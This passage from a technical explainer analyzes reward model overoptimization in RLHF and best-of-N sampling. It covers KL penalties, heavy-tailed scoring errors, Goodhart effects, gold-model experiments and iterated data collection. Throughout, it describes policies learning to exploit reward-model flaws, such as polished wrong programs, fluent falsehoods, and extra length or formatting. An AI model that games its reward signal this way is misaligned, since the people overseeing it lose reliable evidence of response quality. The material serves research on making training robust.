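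2. The average true quality of its responses is ∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

The first part holds because the KL divergence depends only on how the scores are distributed, and rearranging the scores doesn't change their distribution. In the second part, f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the response that scores u, so it is the same function as the quality curve. The formula is the best-of-N integral with a different weight.

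Zhang and colleagues calculated the results for several choices of f, including the reversed best and worst fractions used in the table above. They concluded that overoptimization arises mainly from errors in the high-reward region. A model that is wrong there looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. They also concluded that ranking only the best responses correctly is nearly enough. A model that ranked the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest quickly approached the best possible results at a moderate KL divergence. When they varied the share of responses ranked correctly, even the worst case was close to optimal at around 40%.

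The fourth model in the table is the most striking example of the second conclusion. It gets 81% of pairs wrong, yet at N = 64 it does almost as well as the correct model.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes how a neural network learns a reward and reaches a compatible conclusion. Training exponentiates the learned score, so the policy's value depends on errors where that score is high. Lowering β raises the possible gain but also makes the reward harder to learn well enough, so only a limited range of β values is suitable.

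The theorem supports a broader description of the harmful errors than the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is a failure to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. The exponential weight in the formula depends on a response's score, whatever its true quality. The last model in the table satisfies every condition of the theorem and orders the best 99% of responses perfectly. Its one serious mistake is to score the worst responses highest, which does far more damage than confusing great responses with excellent ones. Ranking the best responses correctly is nearly enough only if the reward model also scores everything else below them, as it does in the cases Zhang and colleagues calculated.

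### How far the assumptions hold

The even spread of quality in the example is mostly a choice of units, because replacing each response's quality with its rank among the starting policy's responses always produces an even spread. The average is then the probability of beating a random response from that policy. But ranks don't show how much responses differ in quality. Reversing the order of the best tenth does little harm if those responses are nearly equal in quality, but a lot if quality has a long upper tail. The few gold-score distributions that Aouad and colleagues examined had the longer tail at the bottom. In that case, misordering the best responses would do less harm than the example suggests, and giving bad responses high scores would do more.

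The even spread of *scores* is a stronger assumption, because training uses the raw scores. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.5. The optimized policy then has a KL divergence of 2 and gives 37% of its probability to the top 1% of scores. With evenly spread scores and the same KL divergence, the top 1% would receive 18%. If the scores instead bunched together at the top, the policy would spread its probability more evenly among the best-scored responses.

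Real reward models also break the assumption that a score depends only on true quality, as the very different scores for equally correct Wimbledon winners showed. The formula still works if f⁻¹(u) is replaced by the average quality of responses with the same score, and the best-of-N integral already uses such an average. The weights stay the same, but the way average quality changes with score can depend on how often very large errors occur.

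*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a superficial feature contributes to the score.

| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Best-of-4 sampling raises the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, because C is rare and the score ranks A above B. Best-of-64 sampling selects C 73% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.54.

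The same scores have a much smaller effect under KL-penalized training. C leads A by only 0.02, so with β = 0.1 C's probability rises from 2% to just 4%, and average acceptability reaches 0.82. C would become more likely than A only if β were below about 0.006. So when the top scores are close together, an error in their order can ruin best-of-N while barely affecting a trained policy.

The last assumption is that training reaches the exact optimum. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They retrained a reward model to give more credit for headers and lists, then continued training the policy for 400 steps at three values of β. At the optimum, the response to a small change in the scores should be inversely proportional to β. The amount of formatting leveled off, but dividing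 β by four increased the final change by a factor of only 1.9. The researchers suggest that training acts like an extra KL penalty, though in a later test this effect appeared after an increase in the credit for formatting and not after a cut.

A policy can be far from the optimal policy and still do almost as well on its own objective. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the shortfall on that objective equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. With β = 0.005, a divergence of 4 lowers the objective by only 0.02 points. A policy that stops short of the optimum gives less weight to the highest scores than the exponential formula implies, so errors in those scores do less harm than in Zhang and colleagues' calculations.

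### What training responds to at the start

A small training step changes a policy's average quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and score over its current responses. This follows from differentiating the exponential weights at their starting point. Each response counts in proportion to how far its score lies from the average, so high scores matter no more than low scores that are equally far from it.

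For the invented models, reversing the order of either the best tenth or the worst tenth of responses lowers the initial rate of improvement by the same 0.2%. Scoring the worst 1% above everything else lowers it by 6%. The model that ranks only the best tenth correctly has a negative covariance, so training against it initially makes the policy worse. Ranking the top responses correctly may be nearly enough at the exact optimum, but a policy that starts among ordinary responses also needs scores that lead it towards the top.

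Wang and colleagues found that covariance predicts real training runs well. They changed how much credit reward models gave for several features, such as headers and closing summaries, and calculated the covariances before training. In six of the eight versions, the forecasts explained 82% of the change in headers, lists and length after 200 steps. (They left out the other two under a rule fixed in advance, because the policy's responses grew until they hit the length limit.)

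How fast a policy learns also depends on how widely the scores of its responses vary. A reward model that orders the top 1% of responses perfectly and gives all the others the same score would work very well for best-of-1,000 sampling. But many training methods draw a small group of responses to each prompt and compare their scores. With groups of eight, 92% of prompts would yield no response from the top 1%. All eight scores would then be equal, and the policy would learn nothing from those prompts.

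Razin and colleagues prove that, however accurate a reward model is, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that the model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. If it is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, and quickly from one that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

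They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating a strong reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained five imperfect reward models and built a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 59% to 66% | 0.31 to 0.63 |
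| True scores with smaller differences | 100% | 0.11 |
| True scores | 100% | 0.26 |

Training with the sixth model raised true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect model worked better than the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The negative correlation means little because it comes from a handful of models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but to raise reward slowly.

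High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up learning of whatever scores well, including mistakes. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in score, but it was inaccurate and true reward did not rise as much. Longer training with an imperfect model also made true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall. Variance therefore matters most early in a run, and accuracy matters more as the run goes on. For best-of-N, which doesn't train the policy, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

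### Harmful, harmless and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the family of methods that raises the probability of responses scoring above the policy's average. In their simplest case, the policy learns about each response separately. Each response has a number, called its logit, that determines its probability, and the logit grows at a rate of

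current probability × (score − current average score).

A response therefore gains ground only if it scores above the average, and it gains slowly if it is rare.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Harmless, because the response loses probability anyway (unless it is one of the best) |
| Wrong score for a very improbable response | Harmless for a limited time |
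| Low score for a common, mediocre response | Can be beneficial, by speeding up the move to better responses |
| Score above the best response's for a bad response | Harmful, because the policy learns to produce it |
| Middling score for a bad response that is more common than the best one | Can be harmful, by delaying the move to better responses |

Some errors in a reward model help the policy learn. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.64, so both responses score well above it, but the mediocre one's logit grows about 175 times faster because the policy produces it much more often. The policy soon produces almost nothing else, and learning nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily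 long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre response a low score makes the reward model less accurate but avoids the delay.

The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that the policy learns about each response independently. In a language model, raising the probability of a mediocre answer can also raise the probability of similar but better answers, and the researchers show that the delay need not occur in that case.

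They found a similar effect in a real language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt included two constraints on the response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start, giving half the reward for meeting either constraint could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. In that case, rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. But giving half the reward worked about as well when the constraints were similarly easy, and it worked better in some cases when they were not.

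Rare responses are harmless in this analysis for the same reason that best-of-N often misses them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N can find a rare exploit only if the base policy writes it often enough for the number of draws. A response with a probability of one in a million has a 0.006% chance of appearing among 64 draws. Training offers weaker protection because it can make the policy steadily more likely to write such a response. In Shang and colleagues' guarantee, the threshold below which a response's probability counts as safely small shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

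A test of whether the classification helps in practice used a modified accuracy measure, which ignores a wrong ordering if the inferior responses score below the policy's average. Across four language models, each trained with 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. However, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The classification therefore helps identify which errors matter, but most of the variation in results has other causes.

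This measure's dividing line is the policy's average score, which starts far below the top 10% or 1% of scores. As training raises the average, errors at middling scores stop mattering and errors at higher scores matter more. A short run may end before the highest scores have much influence, while a long one may depend on them almost entirely.

Wang and colleagues found results consistent with this shift in the importance of errors. They used covariances to predict how six changes to a reward model would affect the gap between its score and a gold score. The predicted ranking of the changes had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking after 20 to 30 steps, but −0.77 after 160 to 200 steps, so the changes that had looked best early on tended to be the worst. The ranking of three ordinary replacements for the reward model, all trained on more data than the original, did not reverse.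 The reversals seemed to correlate with how far the policy had moved from its starting point, but a follow-up test did not find that moving further lowered the gold score, so their cause remains unclear.

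## When does a higher score stop meaning a better response?

When a reward model orders the highest-scored responses poorly, selecting among them by score wastes effort if the quality curve is flat there and does harm if the curve turns down. In the earlier example, the reward model ranked the best tenth of responses in reverse order, and the average quality of best-of-N eventually sank towards 0.9. If the model had ordered that tenth at random, average quality would have climbed towards 0.95 and never fallen.

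Gui and colleagues make this precise by working out what one more draw is worth:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u), taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

A new draw changes the result only if it outscores the best draw so far. It moves the best score from below rank u to above it if the first N draws all lie below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one lies above, which has probability 1 − u. The product is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of the 33rd draw on expected quality depends mostly on the slope of the quality curve near the 97th percentile of scores. Best-of-N can therefore get worse with more draws only if the quality curve falls somewhere. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the expected quality of best-of-N does the same as N grows.

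### Three kinds of independent error

Whether the curve falls depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, with a true quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a true quality of 0. Each response's score is its true quality plus an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't depend on quality.

A response that scores 5 may then be correct with an error of 4, or wrong with an error of 5. If errors of 5 are much rarer than errors of 4, the response is almost certainly correct, but if they are nearly as common, the score is almost no evidence of whether it is correct.

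The table compares three error distributions. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink at a constant exponential rate. Student's t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom, has heavy tails, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

| Score | Share correct, normal error | Share correct, Laplace error | Share correct, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
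| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 80% | 51% |

With normal error, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, and this ratio grows for larger errors, so a higher score always indicates a better response. With Laplace error, the ratio stays at about 4 however large the errors are, so quality levels off as the score rises. With heavy-tailed error, the ratio shrinks towards 1. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a response that scores 100 is correct about as often as one picked at random.

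Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any quality that has an upper and a lower limit. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. As scores rise, the average true quality q of the responses approaches

E[q · exp(λq)] / E[exp(λq)],

where E is the average over all the policy's responses to the prompt. For normal error λ is infinite and the limit is the best possible quality. For Laplace error λ is a fixed number and the limit lies between the average and the best. For heavy-tailed error λ is zero and the limit is the plain average, which makes selecting by score pointless.

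Even in the favorable case, quality improves slowly. If the error is normally distributed and quality is spread evenly over a range, the gap to the best quality eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N). Halving that gap requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 32 to about a million.

In the unfavorable case, the peak can come at a small N. For Student's t errors with one, three and five degrees of freedom, and half the responses correct, the best values of N are about 5, 11 and 23. A more accurate reward model delays and reduces the fall in quality but doesn't prevent it. In one simulation with very heavy tails, when scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the quality of the best-of-N response peaked at N = 12 and fell by half a standard deviation by N = 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and fell by 0.3 standard deviations.

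### Why a KL penalty does not help with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting only responses that score above a very high threshold doesn't improve average quality when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They also asked whether a KL penalty prevents the problem, since developers use the penalty partly to limit damage from reward model errors.

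If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can provably reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy as small as one likes. Suppose that one response in a billion scores above 1,000, and that the chance of exceeding a score t falls as 1/t³. A policy that produces these responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead produces responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score rises by the same amount and the KL divergence is 0.0003. Nearly all these scores come from error, so true quality doesn't improve. If scores were normally distributed, producing responses 1,000 standard deviations above the average 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 5,000.

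If the reward model's error is normal and independent of quality, the optimal policy under KL-penalized training has the same average quality as it would with a perfect reward model, although it moves further from its starting point to get there. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β), which is exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). The second factor has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out. This argument works only if the average of exp(error/β) is finite. For Laplace error, that requires β to be larger than the error's scale, and for heavy-tailed error the average is never finite.

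The policies in the heavy-tail proof are only one way to get a high score, and Kwa and colleagues note that real training may not find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, though its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored about 2 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by 0.02 points.

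This is moderately reassuring, but a sample of 16,000 responses cannot show what happens with one-in-a-million responses. The result is also puzzling, because light-tailed error that is independent of quality should never cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that a reward model's errors are not independent of quality.

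### When bad responses have the noisiest scores

If errors are larger for some responses than for others, selecting by score can be worse than picking at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a quality of 1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half are bad, with a quality of 0 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. A good response outscores a bad one 67% of the time, so best-of-2 does better than a random pick.

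A good response scores 6 only if its error is five standard deviations, which is extremely rare, whereas a bad response needs an error of only three. Good responses score one point higher on average, but the scores of bad responses are noisier, and the one-point advantage matters less as scores rise. Only a quarter of the responses scoring above 3 (about the top 4.5%) are good, and only one in 200 of those scoring above 5.

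Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the quality of best-of-N responses converges on whichever level has the noisiest scores. This helps if the best responses have the noisiest scores, but if the worst ones do, quality converges on the worst level available. Their simulations used six levels of correlation between score and quality. When scores were noisiest for bad responses, quality rose and then clearly fell at the four lowest correlations, with peaks between N = 4 and N = 32. In the worst case, it ended below that of a random pick. At the two highest correlations, there was no clear fall by N = 512, the largest value tested. When scores were noisiest for good responses, quality was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations.

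An early example of the same kind appears in a footnote by Kwa and colleagues, in which only responses of middling quality have noisy scores. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. (The footnote gives the limiting quality as the overall average. By the reasoning above it should be the top of the noisy band, but quality stops rising either way.)

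For checkable answers, Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for where the trouble starts. If correct answers have an average score of μ₁ and a standard deviation of σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower average μ₀ but a larger standard deviation σ₀, the highest-scored wrong answer catches up with the highest-scored correct one at about

N = exp( (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) ).

For the earlier invented example, with averages of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, this gives a crossing point of about 7. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1 raises it to about 3,000. The reward model's accuracy on pairs of correct and wrong answers determines whether best-of-2 beats a random pick, while the tails of the two distributions determine what happens at large N.

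Bad responses may often have noisier scores than good ones. A reward model gives low scores to some bad responses, such as gibberish or insults, but very high scores to others, such as fluent falsehoods. This would be a fault in how the model scores bad responses, even though the resulting errors appear among the highest scores.

### The experiments that established overoptimization

The best-known evidence that quality falls comes from the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 1.2 billion. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no noise.

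The gold scores followed simple curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

- best-of-N gave a gold score of d(α − βd), and
- reinforcement learning gave a gold score of d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using N up to 1,000, then tested it at N up to 60,000.

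Regression toward the mean roughly corresponds to a lower α, which makes gold scores rise more slowly than the reward model's own scores but can't make them fall. The β term makes them fall. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, across the whole range of sizes. Training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced their fall, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

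Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. Policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores at a given KL divergence than those trained without it, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

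Gao and colleagues recognized that independent normal error could not explain the fall. They attributed it mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The learned rewards for the simulated robots failed in the same way on movements outside their data.

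The gold model may also have misjudged unfamiliar responses, so part of the fall in its score might not reflect a decline in what people would prefer. But the gold model and the small models shared an architecture, and any errors they had in common would have hidden some of the decline. We can therefore be more confident that the responses got worse than about how much worse they got.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

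### Two reward models that come to disagree

Anthropic's split-data test is often cited as further evidence of the same fall. The researchers trained a reward model on each half of the comparisons and trained policies against one of them, which eventually gave higher scores than the other. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the researchers trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other they used a reward model the same size as the policy.

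Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model trained on the other half of the data. The researchers concluded that reward models become less robust at higher scores.

The gap between the two scores can grow while responses are still improving, because the winner's curse produces such a gap even when a reward model is equally noisy everywhere. Evidence of harm would require the second model's score to fall, and even then that score could be wrong.

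Anthropic found less damage in its tests with people. Crowdworkers compared best-of-N responses for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and clearly preferred responses chosen with higher N. They also judged that policies improved significantly during reinforcement learning, though by less than the reward model predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with each policy. These tests suggest that in open-ended conversation, responses were still improving at the levels of optimization Anthropic used.

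### Failures on public sets of checkable answers

Gui and colleagues used a public benchmark called PPE to look for cases where response quality falls as the predicted reward rises. PPE contains 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts in each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, following precise instructions, and short Python programs (MBPP+). Thirteen trained reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the four highest-scored responses to a prompt with all 32.

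In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were correct more often than the average response. The other six combinations were all on the Python programs.

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Best N | Correctness lost between best N and N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
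| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus-7B clearly showed the classic pattern of a rise followed by a fall. For four of the others, picking a response at random worked better than any amount of selection. The results for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many combinations were tested.

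Failures were therefore rare overall but common in programming, where six of thirteen reward models had them. Changing the cutoff made little difference. Considering only the top two responses added one failure, on the science questions, and considering the top eight removed one.

The reward models that failed were also poor at ordering pairs of programs in general. Two did slightly better than a coin flip and four did worse. An ordinary accuracy test on programming would have found the failures almost as reliably as examining the highest scores. The simulations show that a reward model can have good overall accuracy and still have a falling curve, but the benchmark contains no example of this.

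The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to pass a syntax check and to define the requested function, and more likely to have explanatory text around the code. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and about 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did well with programs from some models and badly with programs from others.

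To check that the test could detect failures elsewhere, the researchers included a deliberately naive model that scores responses by their length. This model failed on all five tasks.

A second study drew 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it. One of these 16 conditions showed a clear failure. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model saw only the answers to the MATH-500 problems, correctness peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points).

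We can infer little about normal use from this failure, which probably came from a change of format. In the failing condition, the answer stood where the reward model expects a user's message. The failure disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, so the missing question did not cause it.

Wasted sampling is easier to see in the conditions where the reward models saw the questions. On the grade-school problems, all four models reached their best result between N = 12 and N = 24. Going on to N = 256 changed correctness by less than a percentage point, and the change could have been zero. On MATH-500, only one of the four was still at its best at N = 256. More than ten times as much sampling therefore often brought no detectable benefit or harm. Part of the reason may be that once the chosen response to a prompt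 is correct, more sampling can't improve it.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Reports of overoptimization are frequent, yet the public answer sets contain few examples of it. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The most obvious factor is how hard the researchers optimized. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of 2.5 from the starting policy and best-of-256 has 4.5, while the largest best-of-N test by Gao and colleagues reached 10. Reinforcement learning can reach much higher values, though KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because reinforcement learning needs far more of it to reach the same score. More importantly, a long training run can produce responses that the original policy would almost never have written and that best-of-32 is unlikely to find.

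The reward models also differed in size. Those in the gold-model experiments had as few as 3 million parameters, and the experiments on the amount of data mostly used models with 12 million. The public benchmark's models had between 1.8 billion and 340 billion. The fall shrinks steadily as reward models grow, so it's unsurprising that the larger ones showed less of it over a much shorter range.

The studies also measured different kinds of quality. Correctness is easy to verify, but it misses everything else that makes a response good. If selection by score made correct answers wordier or more flattering, a test of correctness would not detect the change. Nor can such a test show whether a reward model distinguishes great answers from excellent ones, because both count as correct. Gold models and AI judges measure these other qualities, but they also make mistakes on unusual responses. Human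 judgments of open-ended responses at large N or after long training would resolve much of this uncertainty, but they are scarce.

Selective reporting probably plays a part too, because researchers who propose a remedy for overoptimization need a setting in which it occurs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), for example, shows the performance of ordinary best-of-N rising and then falling as N grows, for comparison with its own method, which keeps improving. Such experiments show that overoptimization happens, but not how often. The public benchmark is better evidence of how common it is because it covers every combination of its tasks and reward models, although its reward models and policies date from 2024.

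These findings suggest that with a competent reward model and a small N, quality is more likely to flatten than to fall. Falls become likely when the reward model is poor at the task, or when a policy trains long enough to produce responses unfamiliar to the reward model. Nobody has shown that falls are common for large reward models at the amounts of training developers now use.

### A rising curve at N = 32 is no guarantee

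The results at N = 32 can't be extended to larger N. Suppose one response in 100,000 is terrible but scores higher than all the others. Best-of-32 selects such a response for about 0.03% of prompts, too few for an ordinary test to detect. Best-of-100,000 selects one for 63% of prompts. A benchmark task with 512 prompts and 32 responses to each has about 16,000 responses, and there is an 85% chance that it includes none of these terrible ones.

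Gui and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. For any set of results up to some N, another quality curve matches them as closely as one likes but brings best-of-N back down to the average at larger N. This can happen when a reward model has well-behaved errors on nearly all responses and heavy-tailed errors on a tiny share of them. A smaller share delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. A cap on N chosen from labeled samples has the same limitation, because the samples can't establish that any N larger than the number of responses sampled per prompt is safe.

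Some of these delayed falls will never matter in practice. In one simulation, the errors had only slightly heavy tails, and the quality of the responses picked by best-of-N was still rising at N = 512. In theory it must eventually return to the average, but at the rate the researchers derive, N would have to grow a billionfold to halve the advantage over a random pick.

Training can expose a rare flaw in the reward model much sooner than best-of-N. A run may sample hundreds of thousands of responses across all its prompts, and if the same kind of response exploits the flaw on many prompts, finding it on one makes the policy more likely to produce it on the others. At the KL-penalized optimum with β = 0.1, the odds of a response that scores two points above all the others increase by a factor of about 500 million, so a response that started with a probability of one in 100,000 would end up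 with almost all of the probability.

To test best-of-1,000 directly, a developer must generate and score 1,000 responses per prompt, but people need to judge only the one with the highest score. For a trained policy, people need to judge a sample of its responses from the end of training, because those from the start may include none like the ones it writes now.

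## Can a reward model be made more accurate on the best responses?

Developers can address a shortage of comparisons between excellent responses by collecting more such comparisons, and policies improve when they do. But few experiments have tested whether the reward model then ranks the best responses more accurately, and a policy can improve for other reasons.

### Comparing the improved policy's responses

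Bai and colleagues blamed their reward models' unreliability at high scores on a lack of data there. They proposed *iterated online RLHF*, which repeats three steps:

1. Train the best possible policy against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers compare responses from that policy.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model on the mixture.

Anthropic did this roughly once a week. The method directly makes pairs of top responses more common. If half of the new policy's responses are as good as the old policy's top 1%, a quarter of random pairs consist of two such responses, compared with one in 10,000 with the old policy.

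Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained this way to earlier ones, but the newer policies were also trained with about 20% more comparisons and better settings. To control for these differences, the researchers compared two datasets of equal size. One contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage of collection. The other contained about 15,000 from each of three sources: the first stage, best-of-N sampling and the online policies. They trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data, so the newer comparisons were more useful than the roughly 29,000 older ones they replaced.

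The test does not show why the new comparisons helped more. The prompts also differed between runs, because each run took most of its training prompts from its own comparisons. The researchers compared the policies, not the reward models' accuracy on top responses. The new data may have helped by training the reward model to make finer distinctions between good responses, or by showing it new kinds of bad response that optimized policies produce.

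One drawback of the method is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so comparisons between them are less informative. Anthropic partly addressed this by having crowdworkers talk to several snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also points out that online collection usually relies on the policy's own randomness to turn up new responses. Raters therefore can't compare an excellent kind of answer if the policy has stopped writing it.

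Older comparisons remain useful. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated a reward model with early comparisons, comparisons between the new policy and the previous one, or a mixture of the two. The mixture produced the best policy. This fits the earlier argument that comparisons among top responses alone would not show how those responses compare with the rest.

### How far repeated rounds help

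Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of people, labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had only 70 million.

The first round ended in severe overoptimization, with the policy's gold score falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high KL divergences, whether the researchers trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, a sample of them, or only the latest 1,000.

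The reward model trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first one, so its greater robustness must have come from which responses the gold model compared. Training on all the comparisons worked better still, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, but by the end it used four times as many comparisons.

Averaging the reward models from different rounds was little better than using only the newest one, although combining them helped more when each had 160 million parameters. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the safest option. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had overoptimized, partly because its responses had become too uniform.

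For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. This is expected if gains grow roughly logarithmically with the number of comparisons. When a developer keeps all the data, the second round doubles it but the fourth adds only a third. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of the two models' scores, since averages can hide disagreement about the highest scores. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

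*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a similar leveling off when it retrained the reward model as a summarization policy changed. The policy's win rate, judged by a gold model, rose from 59.7% with ordinary training to 68.6% with two rounds, 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. These figures come from a single run.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a product with millions of users. It describes 15 successive versions of Meta's models for chatting with fictional characters, each built partly on conversations with earlier versions. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. This shows that repeated collection can keep producing gains on a real product. But the versions differed in many ways besides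 the reward model's data, and people may spend more time with a chatbot without getting better responses.

### Borrowing excellent responses from a stronger model

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the policy to improve can take excellent responses from a stronger model. The risk is that the reward model learns to recognize the source. Suppose every comparison pairs a stronger model's response with one from the policy, and the stronger model's response wins 95% of the time. A reward model can then be 95% accurate by spotting the stronger model's usual phrases and layout. It will be little use for ranking two responses from the policy, because it will favor whichever sounds more like the stronger model.

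In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested a dataset with nearly this design. They paired responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3 with responses from its 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumed that the larger model's response was better in every pair. A reward model trained on these pairs scored 39.0% on RewardBench 2, while one trained on random pairs from 30 models, labeled by an AI judge, scored 56.8%. They attribute the poor result to a lack of variety in the responses, but a reward model that had learned to recognize the larger model's style would also score poorly.

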